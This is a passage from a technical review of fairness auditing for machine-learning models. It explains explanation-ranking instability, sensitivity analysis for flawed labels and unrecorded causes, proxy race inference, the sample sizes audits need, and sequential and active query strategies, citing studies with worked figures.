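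This result is about guarantees, and the models people train in practice might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used SHAP to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

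The theorem covers only some of the cases that matter to a fairness auditor. It applies to numerical inputs such as age and income, and the researchers say they could extend it to categories with more than a few values, but it doesn't cover yes-or-no inputs. It also doesn't cover very simple models, such as one that just adds up weighted inputs, for which SHAP gives the right answer.

An auditor who can query the model can get a more reliable answer by changing the input and checking the output. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output cannot change faster than the inputs, and calculate how many random queries are needed to tell whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by at least 1%. For ten inputs together, about 20,000 queries detect such an effect roughly 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five queries are enough for a single input.

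### Why retraining can reorder the list

Even when a ranking describes one model correctly, it may not describe the next version. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
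- Stable: the same ranking applies to every retrained version of the model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair. This is unrelated to completeness in the previous proof.

The proof assumes only that retraining can reverse the order of two inputs' scores, such as those of income and the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one first, say income, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every version of the model. But in a version where the debt ratio scores higher, a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

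How much this proof matters depends on how often its premise holds, and a simple example shows that it can. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's nearest bank branch, and one branch is nearest for everyone in postcode A and for nobody else. One trained model might rely on postcode and another on branch. Both models approve the same people and have the same 30-point gap, but in each model the feature it doesn't use has an importance score of zero.

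Gradient boosting, a common way to train models on tables of data, makes such differences more likely. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated inputs, that input gets credit for much of the information they share, leaving less for the other. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* identifies this as the reason SHAP rankings change when developers retrain such models. In an idealised calculation by Caraker and colleagues, a correlation of 0.9 makes the input used first 5.3 times as important as the other. In their experiments, the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often.

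Other kinds of model have the problem too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that two models with nearly the same accuracy can give scores of opposite sign to the same input. The input would then appear to help an applicant in one model and hurt the applicant in the other.

Correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable, because the inputs must also be about equally important. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two inputs' average scores over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. The chance that a particular model reverses the average order is roughly

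$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% when the inputs are equally important, 16% when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, and 2% when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$.

In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nucleus size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a consumer loan dataset, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped ranks, because age was about three times as important.

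### What the instability means for an audit

Caraker and colleagues draw a corollary for fairness audits. Suppose an auditor flags a proxy, such as postcode, if it ranks above a correlated input that seems harmless, such as income. If the two inputs are equally important on average, an audit of one trained model will flag the proxy half the time. Two auditors who examine separately trained versions of the model will disagree half the time.

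The researchers compare such an audit to a coin flip, but that is the worst case. They state the corollary for inputs of "similar" importance, but their formula gives 50% only for equal importance. Among 674 real pairs in which $\Delta$ was less than half of $\sigma$, the order reversed 18% of the time on average, while the formula predicts 40%. The corollary also applies only to audits that depend on the order of two inputs. In the branch example, an auditor who compared the groups' approval rates would find the same gap in both versions.

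Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of the rest.

The researchers consider the 68% figure conservative, because 20 models are too few to catch every pair that reverses slightly more than 10% of the time. But using so few models can also make stable pairs look unstable. They calculate that a pair that truly reverses 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, it would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable. A single unstable pair near the bottom of a ranking also may not matter. In a separate test on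 the census income data, 10 of 91 pairs were unstable.

The consequences can be serious when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal, as US law requires. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

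Their remedy is to average the importance scores over many retrained models and report a tie when two inputs are too close to separate. In the loan simulation, averaging over the 25 models gave every refused applicant a stable main reason, and 12% of the cases were ties between kinds of income. To bring the chance of a reversal down to 5%, the number of models needed is about

$$M = 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

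This can take a lot of computation. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, $\Delta$ was only about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so the formula requires about 120 models. With 25 models, the averaged order still reversed 30% of the time. When inputs are that close in importance, an auditor would usually do better to report their combined importance.

None of this applies to an auditor who examines one fixed model. That model's ranking is reproducible, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the whole set of models that training could have produced. A regulator who wants to know why a bank's current model refused certain people should use scores from that model, rather than an average over 25 others that played no part in those refusals.

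Some versions of SHAP use random sampling, so the scores for a fixed model can vary a little between calculations. For one neural network trained on the breast cancer data, 11% of pairs were unstable across repeated calculations with 50 comparison records, and 4% with 200. When the network was retrained, 87% of pairs were unstable. An auditor can reduce the sampling error by using more comparison records, but should not assume that a ranking still holds after the company retrains its model.

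### Using a ranking to choose what to test

A model may have hundreds of inputs, and an auditor rarely has time to test them all. The auditor can use a ranking to decide where to start. A ranking that is somewhat wrong does little harm here, because later tests can correct it. The ExpGA program uses importance rankings to choose the starting points of its search for discriminatory pairs. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley scores to find the inputs that contribute most to a measure of discrimination against individuals, so that developers know which parts of the training data to change.

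For differences between groups, each input's contribution to the gap is a better starting point than its ordinary importance score. The auditor can combine this with a measure of how strongly each input reveals group membership, such as the one Sharma proposes. Inputs that do both are natural first candidates for testing. If several of them are correlated, the auditor should test them together, since the model could have used any of them.

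Once the auditor has chosen an input, it can help to see where in the input's range the gap between groups appears. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a profile that plots this gap against an input such as age or monthly income. A gap only among applicants under 25, for example, would call for different tests from a gap at every age. The paper warns against reading these profiles as importance scores or as causal effects. To find out whether an input produces the gap, the auditor still has to change the input and measure the gap again.

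## How far an audit's conclusion depends on its assumptions

An auditor can measure a gap precisely and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the records may not measure what the auditor assumes. Arrest records miss people who reoffended without getting caught, for example, and a lender's repayment records leave out everyone it refused. Assumption sensitivity analysis measures how wrong such an assumption would have to be before the conclusion changed. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

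### Finding where the verdict changes

The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the assumption, such as "the police arrested everyone who reoffended".
2. Choose a number, called the sensitivity parameter, for how badly the assumption fails. Here it could be the share of people with no new arrest who did reoffend.
3. For each value of the parameter, calculate the smallest and largest gap that the data allow.
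4. Find the value at which the verdict could change, and judge whether reality is likely to be that bad.

Suppose an auditor checks a reoffending score in two groups, each with 500 people who have no new arrest. The score labelled 200 of them higher risk in group 1 and 150 in group 2. The false positive rates are therefore 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

Now suppose that up to $h$ of the 500 people in each group did reoffend, but the police never caught them. They don't belong in the calculation, because a false positive is someone who did not reoffend. The gap is smallest if the score had flagged all $h$ of them in group 1 and none in group 2:

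$$\frac{200-h}{500-h}-\frac{150}{500-h}=\frac{50-h}{500-h}.$$

This reaches zero when $h$ is 50. Group 1 therefore has the higher false positive rate as long as, in each group, fewer than 10% of the people with no new arrest reoffended.

That worst case is far-fetched, because the score would have to flag every uncaught reoffender in group 1 and none in group 2. The auditor might instead assume that the score flags caught and uncaught reoffenders at the same rate, say 60% in both groups. The gap is then smallest when all the uncaught reoffenders are in group 1, and it reaches zero only when $h$ is 167, a third of the 500.

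| Uncaught reoffenders in each group | Possible gap, no further assumption | Possible gap, same flagging rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Up to 25 | 5.3 to 15.8 | 8.9 to 11.6 |
| Up to 50 | 0 to 22.2 | 7.8 to 13.3 |
| Up to 100 | −12.5 to 37.5 | 5.0 to 17.5 |

The formulas behind this example come from *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), which builds on an earlier analysis of COMPAS by Fogliato and colleagues. The paper proves that, under the extra assumption, the measured false negative rate is correct however many reoffenders the police miss. If the score treats caught and uncaught reoffenders alike, the caught ones are a representative sample of all reoffenders.

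An unrealistic assumption can therefore make a fragile result look robust. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting the analysis with few assumptions and then adding others, so the auditor can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

### Wrong outcomes, missing people and outside policies

The method in *The Fragility of Fairness* needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and decision. The auditor starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the basic graph, a person's group affects their other characteristics, and both affect the outcome and the model's prediction. The researchers then extend the graph for three sources of error:

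- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters, as managers' ratings do for good work. The graph gains a recorded outcome, which depends on the true outcome, the group and possibly other characteristics. The parameter is the share of people whose recorded outcome is wrong.
- **Selection.** The data leave out some of the people the auditor cares about. The graph gains a variable for whether a person is in the data, which depends on their group, their characteristics and sometimes their outcome. The parameter is the share of people missing.
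- **Policies outside the model.** The organisation influences outcomes through its other decisions. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group will default, and the defaults will seem to justify refusing them loans. The graph gains the policy as a cause of the outcome, and the parameter is the policy's average effect. The auditor then asks what the error rates would be if everyone faced the same policy.

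To assess selection bias, the auditor also has to decide whom the data should include. If women know that a firm rarely hires women, few will apply. An audit of the applicants could then find equal treatment but miss the women who didn't apply because of the firm's reputation.

The auditor doesn't see people's other characteristics, so the method represents them with a hidden variable that can affect both the outcome and the prediction. Each observed variable has only a few possible values, so the hidden variable can determine them in only finitely many ways. Each possible causal model can therefore be written as a list of probabilities. A program searches for the smallest and largest gaps among the lists that are consistent with the data and the parameter. If the program stops early, its range is still valid but may be wider than necessary.

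These errors are common in the datasets that fairness researchers use. Fawkes and colleagues list 12 benchmark datasets that involve a concrete decision. By their assessment, 9 have proxy labels, 11 have selection problems, 11 have outcomes that outside policies affect, and 8 have all three. (The paper's summary gives 69%, 85% and 85%, which don't quite match its own list.)

### Which measures are most fragile

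To compare fairness measures, the researchers trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, including COMPAS, census income and German credit data. They trained each classifier to satisfy one of six measures, then calculated how badly it could be violating that measure as the data errors grew.

Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it compares selection rates without using the outcome, so wrong outcomes can't affect it. Equalised odds was more fragile than a comparison of false positive or false negative rates alone, because the researchers scored it by whichever of the two gaps was larger.

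Predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcomes in each group, was the most fragile. This may be partly because errors in the recorded outcomes can be concentrated among the people a model flags. For example, if a model flags 10 of 100 people and 5 of the 100 recorded outcomes are wrong, all 5 errors could be among those 10, and the share of flagged people who reoffend could be wrong by 50 percentage points.

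The most fragile fairness measures varied by dataset. In the COMPAS and census data, for example, predictive parity among flagged people stood out as fragile. In the German credit and law school data, the most fragile measures tended to be predictive parity among people the model had not flagged and the comparison of false negative rates.

Errors can also combine. For a census model trained to satisfy equalised odds, 5% of outcomes being wrong and 5% of people being missing were together enough to raise the largest possible violation to the maximum the measure allows.

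Demographic parity is still not the right measure for every audit, because it misses unfairness that can be detected only by looking at outcomes.

### Causes that nobody recorded

A causal analysis can be wrong even when every record is accurate, if a factor missing from the data influences several of the variables. Kilbertus and colleagues study this problem for counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group.

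In their main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In the causal graph, race influences both inputs, and earlier grades influence test scores. To build a fair predictor, the researchers use only the part of each input that these causes don't explain. This works if the unexplained parts are unrelated to each other. But private tutoring, for example, could raise both a student's grades and their test score. The estimated effects of race would then be wrong, and the predictor might not be fair.

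The sensitivity parameter is the correlation $p$ between the two unexplained parts. For each value of $p$, the researchers refit the causal model and use it to work out what each student's grades and test score would have been had they been of another race. They then give the original predictor both versions of the student and average the squared differences between its predictions:

$$\text{CFU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\hat\epsilon_i)-f(\hat\epsilon_i')\big)^2.$$

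Here $\hat\epsilon_i$ is the unexplained part of the real student's inputs, $\hat\epsilon_i'$ is the same quantity for the imagined version, and CFU stands for counterfactual unfairness. An auditor can decide what level of CFU is unacceptable, find the smallest $p$ that reaches it, and ask experts whether unrecorded causes could be that strong.

In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as $p$ moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the fitted model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last climb. If so, only the slow rise in the middle is informative about unrecorded causes.

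At every value of $p$, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. The same was true when the researchers predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from a 2014 survey. But this comparison is weak because they scored an ordinary predictor by how far its predictions differed from the fair predictor's. Any differences that had nothing to do with race would also raise its unfairness score.

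In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) sample many causal models that fit the COMPAS data and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This method doesn't require them to set a strength for the unrecorded causes. They count scores above 5 as high and divide the gap between groups into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from group to score, the indirect effect runs through criminal history or the current charge, and the spurious effect comes from shared causes, such as where someone lives.

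| Percentage points | Black compared with other defendants | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap in high scores | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 |
| Spurious effect | 23.5 to 27.7 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The ranges for sex include both positive and negative effects, so they don't show where that gap comes from. The range for race looks far more informative, mostly because of the causal graph, which the researchers drew using their own judgement and software that infers causes from data. The graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the spurious effect has to equal the whole observed gap, and the range around it mostly reflects sampling error.

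COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race under the same graph. If race affects how often the police arrest someone, and therefore the length of their criminal record, the graph is wrong and some of the gap is an indirect effect. The range of 23.5 to 27.7 does not account for that possibility.

### When race has to be inferred

Many auditors don't know anyone's race. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect it except for mortgages. Regulators have therefore inferred it from names and addresses, notably in a 2013 case over car loans from Ally Bank, and Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers also contemplate inference. The usual method combines a person's surname with the area where they live:

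$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname and area})\;\propto\;P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times P(\text{area}\mid\text{race}).$$

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who are of a given race, and the second is the share of people of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means the method then scales the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near one another. Auditors often then assign each person the most probable race and treat it as fact.

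Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this practice on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when registering. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode area. They then inferred race from first name, surname and area, and compared the results. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters.

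| Group | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Wrong labels mix the groups together. Of the people whom the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White, while 11% of those it labelled White were Black. If $w_{jk}$ is the share of people with label $j$ who really belong to group $k$, and $\beta_k$ is that group's true gap, the average for the label is

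$$\tilde\beta_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\beta_k.$$

This gives $2.08 for the people labelled Black and $0.37 for those labelled White. Mixing alone would therefore reduce the measured gap by more than a third, from $2.66 to $1.71.

The measured gap was larger than the true one because the errors also depend on where people live. The method tends to give people the race that is most common in their area, so it can label White people in mostly Black areas as Black and Black people in mostly White areas as White. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, these errors make part of the difference between neighbourhoods look like a difference between races. Across the 100 areas in the study, labelling errors were larger where the racial mix was further from the state average. The errors were still related to unexplained differences in premiums after the researchers accounted for racial mix, income,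 poverty and unemployment.

Even with ordinary controls, the gap for Black voters was larger using inferred race than using reported race. With age and sex held constant, it was $3.26 using inferred race and $2.55 using reported race. Adding the area's income, poverty and unemployment as controls reduced the gaps to $2.27 and $1.74.

Xin and colleagues warn that using inferred race can both hide real disparities and suggest ones that don't exist. In their data, gaps shrank for some groups and grew for others, but none disappeared and no new ones appeared. The study's design also makes a large effect of location more likely, because the premiums vary only by area, age and sex.

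An auditor can keep the probabilities instead of turning them into labels. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, compared the two approaches in a study of voter turnout among 464,700 people in one North Carolina county, inferring race from surnames alone. The turnout gaps are relative to White voters, in standard deviations.

| Group | Reported race | Probabilities | Most probable race |
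|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Probabilities gave better estimates of the two large gaps and a worse estimate of the small one. Fixed labels can also make a wrong answer look precise. In one of Kurbucz's simulations, fixed labels produced intervals 39% narrower than probabilities did, but those intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

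Using inferred probabilities of race works only if the probabilities are accurate and the clues used to infer race have no separate connection with the outcome. A surname probably has little influence on turnout among people of the same race and neighbourhood. But occupation affects income directly, and when Kurbucz used it to help infer race in census data, one combination of racial income gaps came out at −0.58, compared with −0.08 using the recorded races.

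Without such an assumption, the data usually support only a range. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants with a certain surname and address are Black, nobody knows which 70, and the lender approved 50 of the 100. Between 20 and 50 of the approved applicants could be Black, so the approval rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

### Choosing what to hold constant

Even with accurate records of race, an auditor has to decide which differences between people to adjust for. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a clean payment history and rejects the rest. In group 1, 60 of 100 applicants have a clean history, compared with 40 of 100 in group 2. An auditor who can't see payment histories will find an unexplained 20-point gap in approval rates, but adjusting for payment history removes the gap. If payment history predicts repayment, the apparent discrimination came from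 leaving out a legitimate factor, an error called omitted-variable bias.

Now suppose an employer considers only people with a high-school diploma for promotion, which again means 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. Adjusting for the diploma also removes this gap. But if the job doesn't require a diploma, the rule itself is unfair and the adjustment hides that, an error called included-variable bias. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against such a requirement because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

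Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a way to avoid choosing factors one by one:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that they would default on a loan.
2. Compare the decisions about people in different groups who have the same estimated risk, with no other adjustment.
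3. Imagine an unrecorded factor and vary its strength to find out when the result would change.

A factor then matters only as far as it predicts risk. In the first section's loan model, adjusting for both income and postcode leaves no gap between the groups' approval rates. But all high earners in that model would repay, so their risk is the same wherever they live. Comparing high earners without adjusting for postcode shows that the lender approves 80% of those in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2.

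Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than White people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. These disparities were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that adjusted for every recorded factor. They persisted when the researchers allowed search policies to differ by location, and appeared robust to substantial unrecorded differences.

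The method needs an aim that someone can measure fairly, such as finding weapons. If an employer's only measure of good work is a biased performance review, the estimated "risk" will contain the same bias.

A simpler check is to change the adjustments and see whether the result changes. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does this for software that helps decide whether health insurers will cover a treatment. It recalculates the differences in error rates while adjusting for one factor at a time. The differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within 5 percentage points, while the results for race were less certain because some groups were small. The check shows that no single adjustment produced the main result, but it can't rule out bias from an unrecorded factor.

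### When the range is too wide to decide

If small errors can widen a range until it covers every possible gap, sometimes the correct conclusion is that the auditor can't learn anything about the gap from the data. Reporting a single figure would conceal this. A range that includes zero doesn't clear the organisation, because it may also include a very large gap.

A range can still settle some cases. In one test case in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), the limit on unfairness was 0.05. Even with the strongest unrecorded cause the researchers tried, the lower end of the range was about 0.21, so the system failed across the whole range. The result would be less convincing if stronger causes were plausible, and the paper claims robustness only to "modest" ones.

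When a range is too wide, the auditor can use the analysis to find which information would narrow it most. In the reoffending example, with up to 50 uncaught reoffenders in each group, the gap could be from 0 to 22.2 points. If the auditor knew that the score flags caught and uncaught reoffenders at the same rate, the gap would be between 7.8 and 13.3 points. Confidential interviews about undetected offences could test that assumption, and would probably help the auditor more than another thousand arrest records.

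## How many queries an audit needs and which subgroups it must check

Even when every record is accurate, an auditor who sees too few decisions can miss a real gap between groups or mistake chance for one. The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the gap, the size of the groups and the number of groups compared. If an outsider has to query a company's model for each decision, that number can determine whether the audit is feasible.

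### The sample needed to detect a gap

Suppose an auditor compares two groups of $n$ people, and both selection rates are close to $s$. In the z-test described earlier, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. Here one standard deviation is $\sqrt{2s(1-s)/n}$. For an 80% chance of crossing that line (80% power), the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

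$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2s(1-s)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 2s(1-s)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a 5-point gap near a 50% selection rate, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample. A 10-point gap needs about 390 people per group, a 2-point gap about 9,800 and a 1-point gap about 39,200.

Impact ratios are harder to check when selection rates are low. Selection rates of 50% and 40% have a ratio of 0.8, and about 385 people per group are enough to detect the difference. Rates of 10% and 8% have the same ratio, but detecting the difference takes about 3,200 people per group.

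Small groups further increase the number of queries needed. If an auditor samples applicants at random and the groups are equally large, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 3,140 people in total. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, the total is about 16,500, and at 1% it is about 79,000. An auditor who can choose whom to query can avoid this increase by taking 1,570 people from each group, but only if the smaller group has that many members on record. If it has fewer than about 785, adding more people from the other group cannot raise the power to 80%.

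Comparing error rates takes even more data, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in the sample. If a fifth of loan applicants would repay, an auditor comparing how often the model refuses those applicants has to collect five times as many records as one comparing refusal rates among all applicants.

### Finding no violation and certifying compliance

An auditor who finds no significant gap has not shown that the model is fair. Suppose the selection rates are 52% and 50% in two groups of 200. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −7.8 to 11.8 points, which includes zero but also gaps that most regulators would object to. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval is 0.6 to 3.4 points. The gap is now statistically significant, but a regulator who tolerates gaps of up to 5 points could certify the model.

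The model therefore violates a tolerance $\delta$ if the whole interval lies beyond it and complies if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

What matters for the sample size is now the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. With a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model whose gap is exactly at the limit, and 80% power, certification takes roughly

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 2s(1-s)}{(\delta-\Delta)^2}$$

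people per group, provided the gap is not close to zero. (Near zero, the auditor also has to rule out a large gap in the other direction, which takes somewhat more.) With a 5-point tolerance and rates near 50%, certifying a model whose true gap is 3 points takes about 7,700 people per group, and 4 points takes about 31,000. Proving a violation by a model with a gap of 7 or 6 points takes the same numbers. If the gap is exactly 5 points, no sample will settle the matter.

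The auditor also has to decide whether a false accusation or a missed violation is worse. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) uses different tests for formally certifying a violation, when false accusations are the greater concern, and for early screening, when missed violations are. The certification test limits the rate of false accusations to 5% for models at the edge of the tolerance, and the rate falls towards zero for models well inside it. The screening tests catch more real violations but make more false accusations near the edge.

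The certification test also gives a lower confidence bound, which is the smallest gap still compatible with the data. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor can declare a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is good evidence of a gap, but not that the gap exceeds the tolerance. A bound of zero means the data do not establish a gap. None of these results certifies compliance, because that requires an upper bound below the tolerance.

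### Stopping when the evidence suffices

The calculations so far fix the sample size before the audit starts, when the auditor doesn't know the true gap. If the gap turns out to be 20 points, most of the 1,570 queries per group are unnecessary. Testing the data as they arrive and stopping at the first significant result can use fewer queries, but it raises the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who runs a separate test at the 5% significance level on each of ten batches has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm about a fair model.

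Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round the auditor sees one decision from each group, $\hat Y^0_t$ and $\hat Y^1_t$, and the gambler's wealth becomes

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(\hat Y^0_t-\hat Y^1_t)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on earlier rounds but not on the current one. With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the model approves only the person from the first group, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the person from the second, and otherwise stays the same. If the selection rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check the wealth after every round and declare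 the model unfair as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The expected number of rounds grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, so the audit ends sooner when the gap is large. On credit, census and insurance data, the betting test usually stopped sooner than repeated conventional tests with the same false-alarm rate. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The betting test can detect unfairness, but it cannot show that a model is fair, however long it runs without detecting any.

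*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test that can also conclude that a model is compliant. After each query, the test compares how well the answers fit the best explanation with a gap above 5 points and the best explanation with a gap of at most 5 points. It stops and reports a violation if the first fits 16 times as well as the second, or compliance if the second fits 4.75 times as well as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the records run out, the result is inconclusive.

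The table shows results for two neural networks that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The researchers ran each audit 20 times and counted inconclusive results as incorrect.

| Data and gap between men and women | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts, fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100% of 4,000-query audits |
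| California census, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% of 4,000-query audits |
| California census, false negative rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 95% of 4,000-query audits |
| US census, false negative rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 100% of 3,362-query audits |

The sequential test saved 95% of the queries when the gap was far above the tolerance. In the last row, it saved few queries and usually reached no verdict. That comparison somewhat favors the fixed-sample test, whose verdict was bound to be correct because its 3,362 queries covered every relevant record in the test data. In all four rows, when the sequential test failed, its result was inconclusive, never wrong. However, its stopping limits are rules of thumb and do not guarantee a particular error rate.

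More detailed outputs sometimes reduced the number of queries needed. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues used the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, the number fell from 2,349 to 708. But such an audit tests for a gap in average scores, with its own tolerance, and a model can have equal average scores but unequal selection rates. The raw scores did not reliably speed up the audit for false negative rates.

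### Choosing the most informative queries

Both sequential tests sample people at random. An auditor who knows something about the form of the model can choose more informative queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some unknown income between $0 and $100,000. By always asking about the middle of the remaining range, the auditor can locate the cut-off to within about $100 in ten queries. An auditor who also knows how incomes are distributed in each group can then calculate the gap in approval rates. Estimating that gap to within 1 percentage point from random applicants would take about 19,000 people per group.

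Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalise this idea. The auditor starts with every model the company might be using and works as follows:

1. Discard the models that contradict an answer received so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest gap among the models that remain.
3. If these differ by at most $2\epsilon$, stop and report the midpoint, which is within $\epsilon$ of the truth.
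4. Otherwise, choose the query that does most to narrow the range, and return to step 1.

Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Yan and Zhang prove that about $d$ queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the model applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of $d$ normally distributed inputs. For sufficiently complex models, they prove that no method does much better than random sampling in the worst case. Finding the best query at each step is computationally intractable in general, so their practical algorithm uses somewhat more queries. The guarantee does not hold if the company's model is not on the auditor's list.

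A large language model is too complex for an auditor to list every alternative model that fits the answers received so far. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use small language models as stand-ins. They train two to reproduce those answers, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. They then query the large model with the texts on which the two small models disagree most.

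They measure the gap in ranking accuracy, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They tested a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, and GPT-4.1-mini on predicting people's occupations from biographies. The comparison method drew texts at random within each group.

| Model | Permitted error | Queries, active | Queries, random within groups |
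|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving in queries, a factor of 41, is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the random method's 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. The hate-speech detector also belongs to the same family of models as the stand-ins, which probably helped. The saving was a factor of 5 for GPT-4.1-mini, which is not in that family. The last row is nearly uninformative because GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05.

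Active auditing also replaces some of the querying with other work, since the auditor has to retrain the stand-ins repeatedly and needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct answers. Hartmann and colleagues caution that when the stand-ins differ in design from the audited model, the range between them is a working estimate of the uncertainty and not a guarantee.

### Subgroups that single attributes hide

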